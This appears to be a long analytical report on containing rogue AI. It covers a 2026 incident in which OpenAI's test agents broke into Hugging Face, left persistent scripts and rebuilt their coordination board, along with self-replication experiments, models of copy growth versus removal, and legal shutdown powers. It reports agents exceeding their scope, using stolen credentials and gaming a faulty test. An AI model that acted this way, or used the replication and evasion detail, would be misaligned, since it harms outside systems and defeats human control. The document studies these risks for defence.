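Some agents also left scripts that remained in place after the agents stopped running. These "trip-wires" would report to the board when the scorer ran, to show what it did after an agent had submitted its answer. METR counted 351 trip-wire messages. Shutting down an agent doesn't necessarily stop a program it has left on another machine.

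The incidents gave less support to the advice to map every foothold before cutting anything off. On 19 July the agents used the hours after the alert to gain much more access. It would have been safer to stop the runs first and search afterwards. This option was open to OpenAI, because the agents were on its own machines, but not to Hugging Face.

**People.** Staff mattered more than any helper the agents recruited. Those on call in June left the test running, and others restarted it in July before anyone had understood the message board. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the first mistake is a stop command that was not given when needed, and the second is a pause that ended too soon. In both cases, staff failed to control machines that OpenAI owned.

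The agents made little effort to win people over. They asked the owners of some private datasets for access, and a few owners agreed. One agent considered emailing another owner from the hijacked sandbox and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed, although both were willing to use stolen access.

Some agents refused to join the attack, but none told a person about it. METR's search found only three to six that had considered doing so. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others could see no way to do it. A simple reporting tool inside the sandbox would take almost no effort to add, and OpenAI could have learned from a single report on 11 July what its monitoring missed for another eight days. It is uncertain whether agents would have used such a tool, since over 90% of those already established on the board joined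 the attack.

The faulty test may have been the easiest target of all, but none of the rival views would have identified it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing those tasks, 22% of the total, would have removed most of the agents' reason to cheat. OpenAI could also have told the agents truthfully how it scored their answers. Neither step would work on an AI with aims of its own, but both would have been worth trying here.

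### What the incident couldn't test

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive. Some of them knowingly gave up their own runs to get information for the others. In one experiment, an agent had to disable its own target program, which would almost certainly make it fail its task. The agent that authorised this told it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An AI that meant to outlast its responders would presumably have taken the outage on 4 July as a warning and stored copies of its notes elsewhere.

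The agents were also fairly careful with other people's systems. According to Fortune, every destructive command they sent to Hugging Face's cloud services used a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker willing to delete data could have done far more harm before 13 July, and might have done it as soon as its keys stopped working.

The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. The agents also operated from other companies' machines, but OpenAI could cut off the models directing this activity at any time. The incident therefore offers good evidence about an internal deployment but almost none about a copy running on outside computers, where stopping the runs would be the hardest step.

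The evidence is also weaker for the later events. METR's investigation ended with the events of 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of what worked between 19 and 29 July comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its response succeeded. For the earlier period there are two accounts, and they agree on most points.

### The four Claude incidents

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 were simpler to contain. The Claude models already had an open internet connection, so they didn't have to find a way out. That connection was a single point of failure, so closing it would have contained a model. Ending the exercise would have shut the model down.

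Neither step would have undone what a model had already done outside. Anthropic could stop Claude Mythos 5, but PyPI had to take down the malicious package, and only their owners could replace the leaked credentials. OpenAI and Hugging Face had divided the work similarly, though they didn't know it until 20 July.

The models also differed in what they believed. Claude had talked itself out of believing that its targets were real, so a clear message that they were might have stopped it. Many of OpenAI's agents already knew that Hugging Face was real and out of bounds. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue.

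## Can an AI replace what responders take away?

Taking a resource away from an AI is worthwhile only if the AI can't quickly replace it. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within three days of losing the old one, and Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet in about ten months. People who disagree about which to cut first, an AI's chips, weights or channels, often also disagree about how quickly it could get each of them back.

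### A race between copying and removal

Suppose that every day the running copies of an AI increase by a share g, and responders remove a share r. Then:

tomorrow's copies = today's copies × (1 + g − r)

The number of copies falls only when the removal rate r is larger than the growth rate g. For example, if an AI starts with 1,000 copies and responders remove 15% of the copies each day, about ten will remain after three months if the number grows by 10% a day, but there will be more than 80,000 if it grows by 20% a day.

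A single large strike changes neither the AI's growth rate nor the rate at which responders remove its machines. If responders facing the faster-growing AI seized half its machines in one night, it would still gain a net 5% a day and return to its old size in about two weeks. Persuading cloud providers to check new customers would remove no extra machines that night, but if it cut growth from 20% to 10% a day, the AI would lose machines faster than it gained them and eventually run out.

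Now suppose that 100 of the slower-growing AI's 1,000 copies are hidden from responders. The hidden copies also launch new ones at 10% a day, all visible, which adds ten copies a day to the visible group. That group otherwise shrinks by a net 5% a day, so it levels off at 200 copies, for a total of 300.

| Case | Growth per day | Removal per day | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
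| Responders are faster | 10% | 15% | 215 | 10 |
| The AI is faster | 20% | 15% | 4,322 | 80,730 |
| Responders are faster, but 100 copies are hidden | 10% | 15% of visible copies | 450 | 307 |

Doubling the removal rate to 30% would bring the total down to 150. No removal rate would bring it below 100, because responders can't remove the copies they can't find. Lowering that minimum would require better searching. If one in ten of the hidden group's new copies were hidden too, the group would double every 70 days, however fast responders removed the rest, and that minimum would rise with it.

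Real rates wouldn't stay constant. Growth slows as an AI runs out of machines it can get, and removal slows once responders have found the copies that are easy to find.

### The argument of 2024

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR made the best-known case that rogue agents could keep growing in number. It found no decisive barrier to capable agents earning money, buying hardware and running more copies on it. If they spread over many hidden clusters of chips, it would be impractical for the authorities to find them all. METR's researchers disagreed about how large such a population might become.

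The money matters because an agent that can pay for its own chips needs no human sponsor. At the prices assumed earlier, 24 rented chips cost $1,728 a day and serve 50 agents, or about $35 per agent. If each agent earned $70 a day, together they could pay for that cluster and rent a second one of the same size. Honest work may not bring in that much, since the Claude model that ran Anthropic's office shop in 2025 lost money, but a rogue agent could also steal.

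Critics answer that a larger operation is easier to detect because it needs more suppliers, payments and electricity. They add that governments that took the threat seriously could keep most advanced chips from the AI. Its position would get worse over time as they guarded each new generation more carefully.

Defenders of the argument concede that rogue agents might never get most of the world's chips, and that the ability to replicate wouldn't by itself let them take over. They claim only that AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried.

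Both sides could be right. Suppose that 10,000 agents run on 200 hidden clusters of 24 chips, and that the authorities have a 2% chance each week of finding any given cluster. They are 98% likely to find at least one in the first week, so the operation won't stay secret for long. But if they get no better at searching, about 70 clusters will still be running after a year, even if the agents never replace one.

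The outcome depends on whether finding one cluster helps responders find the others. If the AI rents them all from the same reseller or pays for them through the same account, finding one might expose most of the rest. This is another reason to look for requirements that many copies share. If the clusters have nothing in common, denying the AI new chips would still contain the population of copies, but not eradicate it.

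### Copying in the laboratory

In 2024 nobody had measured much of this. Early tests gave the model free access to the place where it was supposed to copy itself. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on an experiment at Fudan University in China, reports that two open-weight models made running copies of themselves on a separate file system in 50% and 90% of trials. It also points out statistical gaps in the experiment.

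RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying there. It covers these with 86 tasks in 20 families. The researchers tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication yet, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task. The researchers did not test any model on all four parts in a row.

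*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) closed that gap. The team, at Palisade Research, told an agent to break into a web server with a planted flaw, install a model there and start it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Claude and GPT couldn't copy their own weights, because only their developers hold them, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

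| Model | Whose weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
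| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. The smaller Qwen model in the last row needs only one AI chip with 80 GB of memory.

The copies could also copy themselves. The team started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt, and it spread to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, success fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

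Under the growth model, even a 9% success rate might let an AI replace copies faster than responders remove them. A copy that succeeds in 9% of its attempts needs about 11 attempts, on average, to produce one replacement. If each attempt takes an hour, responders have to remove the average copy within about 11 hours to stop the numbers from growing. Air and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder.

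That calculation assumes an endless supply of vulnerable servers, but the AI would probably struggle to find enough of them. Air and colleagues gave the agent the target's address, left out the defences that real companies use, and stored the login details where few real applications keep them. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have AI chips and are easy to break into, but they didn't test this.

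### Spread through a network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that used an open-weight model to work out how to enter each machine. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies of the worm kept retrying the difficult machines.

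Few of the machines needed AI chips. Five were designated as having them, and copies of the worm on the other machines sent their queries to one that could run the model. This makes far more computers useful to an AI, but it also gives responders a smaller group of machines to look for. In the main runs, however, the model ran on the laboratory's shared chips. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine with its own chip in 69% of 32 attempts.

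The worm's growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed because it ran short of machines it could enter. It added about three machines a day on average. An attacker that adds a fixed number of machines a day is much easier to contain than one that keeps doubling. If responders cleaned a fifth of the infected machines daily, a worm that gained three a day would level off at 15 machines.

No defender took part, however, so nobody knows what removal rate a real company would achieve. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had security software. Guan and colleagues also warn that surviving copies can retake a cleaned machine. To prevent this, responders would have to repair each machine's flaw as well as delete the worm.

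Ordinary measures would still help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, notes that dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling credentials, isolating machines and fixing flaws all break the worm's routes. According to the paper, the result is stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden.

### Cheap devices

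If AI chips are the bottleneck, an AI that didn't need them could run in many more places. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this at Anthropic in October by splitting a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the model's speed as 0.39 tokens a second, so a thousand-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

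Zhou and Freeman also tested replication on eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in, reached all eight in four of five trials, but it is far too large for a TV box. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Based on past rates of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

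Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that they told the agents to spread, and that the target machines didn't ask for a password. In his view, they set up the test to succeed, and the results still didn't support their title. According to the Anthropic paper, these results are an upper bound, and nobody yet has a full rogue replicator.

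Kurtzer's objections are strong reasons to doubt that such a thing could spread today. They matter less for planning, because cheap devices often have no password and a person could give the order to spread. Another of the paper's findings may be more important than the headline result. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. An AI could therefore start growing faster during an incident without any change to its weights.

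Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If doubling took three days, the number would grow 26% a day, and responders would have to remove more than a quarter of the devices daily to stop the growth. A defender who finds half of all intrusions within ten days removes about 7% a day. Most households have nobody looking for intrusions, so internet providers and manufacturers would have to do the work.

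But such a population would be slow and not very capable, with no central point to shut off. It would resemble a botnet more than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Responders might live with it for years, as they have with Conficker.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An AI inside its developer's data centre doesn't have to look for chips, so it could grow much faster than one outside. But the people trying to remove it also have more power, because they own the machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR read their internal models' unedited reasoning and gave it private information about how they used and monitored the models.

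METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It thought agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means for a highly robust one. In terms of the growth model, the agents could have started copying themselves, but a company that made removal a priority could have removed the copies faster than the agents made them.

The July attack came after that assessment and fits both halves of it. But the agents weren't trying to survive, so the attack wasn't a hard test of the second half.

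There are other reasons for caution. Companies could ask for redactions, and any of them could have left the exercise without public notice before approving the release of its information. METR stands by its conclusions but says it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. The larger problem is that the models it tested were from February and March. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

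None of these tests measures how often an AI would try to copy itself unprompted. The agents in the Palisade and Anthropic experiments were following instructions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) came closer by giving 21 models a service to run under a changing workload, with the option of launching more copies of themselves. Some launched far more than they needed. Llama-3.1-405B went beyond three copies in 40% of runs and Qwen-2.5-72B in all of them, while two much smaller models from the same families never made any. The excess copying looks like poor judgement about resources, but responders would still have to remove the extra copies.

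### Copied weights and copied instructions

An AI can also come back without its weights if its instructions reach another model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies text that spreads between agents through the files they read. One agent reads the text, treats it as an instruction and passes it on to another. This requires no software flaw, and the two agents may run on different companies' models.

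The two kinds of copying need different responses. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 GB, so sending it through a connection limited to 100 megabits a second takes over two and a half hours, while sending a page of instructions takes a fraction of a second. Limits on outgoing data, locked weights and control of AI chips would do very little to stop the instructions from being copied.

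Instructions have their own weakness because they need somebody else's agent to run them, and the owner of that agent presumably wants them gone. If the agent calls a developer's model over the internet, the instructions pass through the developer's servers every time the agent uses them. The developer could search for the text, block it or cut off the agents that keep sending it. This wouldn't work if the instructions reached an open-weight model on a machine nobody was watching.

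The replacement may also be weaker than the original or have different goals. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in installing Qwen, a different model, on a server in 81% of runs, but every later step would have depended on Qwen, whose success rate at the second step was 9%. Responders should find out which model the copies are running before they estimate how fast an outbreak like this will grow.

Some researchers expect the distinction to fade as models improve. An AI that could reliably copy its weights, or run on an open model, would be much harder to shut down than one that depended on other people's agents. AIs might then spread by text alone mainly where there wasn't enough hardware to run their own weights or an open model.

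The July message board came back without either kind of copying. New agents came up with the idea by themselves, so a search for copies would have found nothing to remove.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful missing number is how many lasting copies one copy makes on a defended network. A test could use Guan and colleagues' methods but plant weaknesses in only a few machines, run normal security software and let a team of defenders respond. If each copy made fewer than one replacement on average before the defenders removed it, the outbreak would die out, and cutting off computing power would be enough in most cases. If each made several, responders would have to attack whatever the copies used to spread.

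Tests should also run for longer, because most of the tests above give the same score to a copy that works for ten minutes as to one that survives a week of restarts and searches. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark that grades a model on whether it can copy itself and whether the copies persist.

Companies could measure their removal rate with drills. Staff would start a harmless set of unauthorised agents without telling the security team, then time how long the team took to find and stop them all. The result would depend on the hour and the day, so companies would need to repeat the drill at different times.

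Responders can estimate the share of copies still hidden with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search separately for rogue copies. One finds 60, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's copies, so it has probably found about half of all copies, which makes the total about 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are still hidden. The estimate fails if some copies are invisible to both teams, so the teams should use methods as different as possible, such as checking electricity and payments in one search and network traffic in the other.

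Developers now have less reason to fund such work. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety framework moved self-replication to a research category that no longer delays a release. Anthropic's policy first made self-replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, then a checkpoint, and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. That year, Anthropic's models went from succeeding occasionally at the Palisade task to succeeding most of the time.

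## How much damage a shutdown may do, and who may order it

If an AI can replace what it loses faster than responders can take it away, responders may be tempted to target something it can't replace, such as the electricity grid or the internet. Hospitals, banks and water companies need those too, so people who agree on what an AI depends on can still disagree about how much to cut off and who should have the authority to do so.

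### Fighting an AI that has spread worldwide

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens the US government or humanity at large. It covers only options with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, and excludes local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre.

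The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear weapon up to about 100 kilometres above the ground. The pulse can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, a one-centimetre wire would pick up 500 volts. Each explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive over 75% of full strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land that strongly would take about 150 explosions. They would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

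The AI's computers might survive the pulse. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens it tenfold, and data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. The pulse would be more likely to wreck the electricity grid, which might stop the AI but would also leave people without power. To other nuclear states it would look like a first strike, and they might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that responders who know which sites the AI is using would do better to cut the power there.

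A worldwide internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI's copies from spreading and working together. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

| Method | What it would take | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell networks how to reach each other | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up new routes through smaller or private networks |
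| Shut down the root servers, which sit at the top of the domain name system | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Use numerical addresses, which don't depend on domain names |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites, private cables and links within each country |

Shutting down the root servers looks the most practical, but it would hurt people more than the AI. A capable AI could manage without domain names, which exist because people can't remember long numbers. Most lookups would also keep working for about a day, until stored copies of the records expired. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important cable groups could disrupt most traffic but wouldn't stop all of it.

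Payments, emergency services, traffic control and much industrial machinery now rely on the internet. Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. Responders would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to coordinate their work.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. The hunter-killer mentioned earlier would delete the rogue AI's copies. The vermin could have a built-in kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. A hunter-killer would have to be capable enough to win while remaining under human control, which may be impossible. It would have the advantage of whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever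 machines it could find.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests they might be used first, followed by an internet shutdown, with a pulse as the last resort. The first two steps could conflict, because a hunter-killer needs the internet to reach infected machines. He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on preventing such a spread and on agreeing joint plans beforehand.

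Neither the pulse nor the internet shutdown is a good target by the tests for a critical vulnerability. Responders might not be able to complete either one, and bystanders couldn't tolerate the loss for long.

### A cabinet that doesn't know who is attacking

A government might not know that its opponent is an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise that tested how officials might respond. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet members that advises the president. RAND ran the same scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

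In the first half, a cyberattack hits robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

Participants wanted to know who was responsible before they chose a response, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had attacked, they would have wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would have wanted China in a broad coalition. Against a rogue AI, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks quickly, and that help would have been hard to get if they were already mobilising against China.

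Military planners also start by identifying the opponent, because they can't find its centre of gravity until they know who it is. But the participants also identified what they called "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that the attackers might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face did something similar in July 2026 when it locked out intruders without knowing whose agents they were.

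Participants in every run doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown of connected machines, and they asked for a list of what to unplug first. They wanted ways to shut down only the riskiest systems, which would require cooperation from the companies that made them, including some abroad. They also wanted to know how such emergency measures would affect the economy and people's lives.

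Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

Analysts took 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and current or former officials took 17. RAND staff drew the findings from notes of the discussions. The exercise is therefore good evidence of what well-informed people would want to know, but it can't show which response would work.

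### When to stop first and check later

Finding out who or what is behind an alert takes time, and a real attack continues meanwhile. Suppose that staff at an AI company receive an alert and need 30 minutes to find out whether it is real. They can stop the suspicious activity now or check first. If p is the probability that the alert is real, then:

expected cost of stopping now = (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary stop

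expected cost of checking first = p × damage done during the check

The cost of stopping a real attack isn't in either line because the staff would have to pay it anyway.

Suppose that one alert in 20 is real and that a real attack does $100,000 of damage an hour (both numbers are invented). Checking first costs 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, on average. The table gives the expected cost of stopping without further checks, both when the alert arrives and once the staff are 90% sure the attack is real.

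| Measure | Cost if unnecessary | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | $500 | $475 | $50 |
| Shut down a cluster | $40,000 | $38,000 | $4,000 |
| Withdraw the model from all customers | $5 million | $4.75 million | $500,000 |

When the alert arrives, pausing the agent is the only measure that costs less than $2,500, so it is the only one worth taking before the check. If the check leaves the staff 90% sure, and certainty would take another hour, the expected cost of waiting would be 90% of $100,000, or $90,000. The staff should then shut down the cluster but not yet withdraw the model.

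A stop that does little damage and is easy to reverse can therefore be automatic, while a more damaging one needs stronger evidence and someone with the authority to accept the damage. Gruetzemacher's three classes of response follow similar reasoning. An early pause also makes later decisions easier, because if it prevents most of the harm from the AI, the staff lose much less by investigating before they do anything bigger.

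If an attack did $10 million of damage an hour, the expected cost of a 30-minute check would rise to $250,000, and the company should then shut down the cluster automatically as well.

The calculation counts every harm in dollars, which is misleading if a false alarm stops a hospital's systems and a patient dies. It also covers only one alert at a time. At 100 alerts a day, 95 of them false, automatic pauses would cost $47,500 a day, and frustrated staff might make the monitor less sensitive. A rogue AI could raise false alarms on purpose to encourage this.

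### Stops that companies control

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the Hugging Face attack, describes the company's 30-minute rule. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

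The new rule makes stopping the default. Staff let the test run continue on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it, but under this rule they would have needed to show that nothing was wrong to keep it running.

OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something, so an attack could run for about an hour before anyone had to pause it. By the calculation above, the company might do better to pause a single agent immediately and use the 30 minutes to decide on anything larger.

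The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. The company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. These measures mostly affected OpenAI's own research, so it could tolerate them more easily than a hospital could tolerate a sudden loss of service.

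Businesses that use agents can buy narrower switches, such as the Salesforce and Nvidia products described earlier. Using these switches causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so they are good candidates for automatic stops.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a switch can exist at any level, from a single chip to a network, and that the person who can operate it may not work for the AI's developer. Before ordering a shutdown, they would want to know where the incident is coming from, which effective measure is least disruptive, who controls that measure, how to reach that person and how to check that the measure worked. An organisation could answer some of these questions in advance by keeping a list of switches and the phone number of whoever controls each one.

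### Nobody has agreed when an emergency begins

Most companies don't have a rule as specific as OpenAI's, and governments have no common rule. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. It also found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

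In their plan for RAND, Somani and colleagues propose that governments and developers agree on a definition and a set of criteria for detecting incidents. Companies would write and practise procedures for escalating them, while governments considered compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Developers would prepare containment measures that they could carry out quickly and adapt to the situation. Somani and colleagues warn that even these measures may fail if an AI has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

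Apollo Research proposes doing more of the work before an incident, by limiting an AI's deployment and permissions. These limits would reduce the damage from a shutdown as well as from an attack. Switching off an agent that only drafts reports disrupts a company far less than switching off one that runs a warehouse.

The five warning levels from the Institute for Security and Technology could supply the missing thresholds. They would be most useful if each level came with a list of permitted measures and the name of an official who could order them. Otherwise, officials might agree that the warning level had risen and still argue about what it allowed them to do.

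### What the US government can order

The US government has already caused a shutdown through export controls, which were meant for something else. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide. Access returned on 1 July.

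Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law about when to use it. The Commerce Department may have started from the power it had, as Freedman suspected military planners of doing, although that power was poorly suited to a service with users everywhere.

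Officials would find it harder to cut off an AI's electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. The paper describes six steps of increasing severity.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | The developer or the business using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
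| Disconnect it or cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| Force a network disconnection | Several network companies | They miss one of the connections |
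| Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines running |

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on known hardware. In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The model's original developer cannot control the adapted agent. If no company will act, the government's realistic option is to seek a court order, which takes time.

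Even a lawful power cut might not work. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a power cut also would not stop an AI that can restart elsewhere before officials finish the paperwork.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model running, cut off users or shut the system down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The bill would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order a proportionate response after an incident. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it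 might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to withdraw its main product.

A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but it has not become law. California is considering similar powers. In September its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order calling for an expert panel to develop new safety measures (Chen, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, 2026), and the state published recommendations in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three Californian and federal proposals that month, none of them enacted.

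### Powers in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission act more directly, by asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power belongs to a regulator, whose procedures could take far longer than an attack. The Act also generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The July attack began at that stage, and most of its agents ran on an unreleased research model.

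Britain has no law written for AI shutdowns. In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament. They could in principle use such regulations to order a British data centre to switch off. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human welfare through the loss of energy, money or communications, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

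In practice, a government can use all these powers only within its own borders. It can fine a foreign company or block its service, but it needs another government's help to switch off a machine abroad.

### Whether to authorise shutdowns in advance

A law could set out beforehand when officials may order a shutdown, so that they wouldn't have to find a legal basis during an attack. The main argument for such a law is speed. The companies closest to the problem may not act, because they fear losing revenue or because the AI has falsified their records. A court that has never seen such a case may need days to rule on an attack that an agent completed in an hour.

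Advance authorisation could also make shutdowns less damaging. The Commerce Department's June order had worldwide effects because it relied on a distinction between users that Anthropic couldn't make. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as smaller measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, which would keep the shutdown reversible and save evidence.

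Critics reply that an official with this power may misuse it or misunderstand the alert. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

The bill's definitions support this criticism. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and both the Hugging Face attack and the four Claude incidents began in cybersecurity tests, so their developers could argue that the law didn't apply. The government might answer that a test is over once agents attack strangers, but the bill doesn't settle the point. But the bill also counts a model hiding any action from a monitor as an incident, even if no damage results. That could cover many minor events, and the secretary would decide which ones justified an order.

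The bill also gives a company little protection against a mistaken order. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, the secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The order remains in force throughout, so a company could lose a week's business before getting an answer. It could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

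The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, claims in its title that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. This could plausibly happen if an attacker stole the credentials of an official who can shut down a widely used model remotely. The attacker could then shut the model down, and the hospitals and power companies that relied on it would all lose it at once. Requiring two people to approve a broad shutdown would reduce this risk but would also slow down a legitimate order.

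The expected-cost calculation suggests a compromise. Officials could be authorised in advance to pause a named account or model during an attack, with the pause ending after, say, 24 hours unless a court extends it. A mistaken pause would then last a day instead of a week. Shutting down a regional network or a power supply would require approval from a higher authority and stronger evidence, except where delay could plausibly kill more people than the shutdown.
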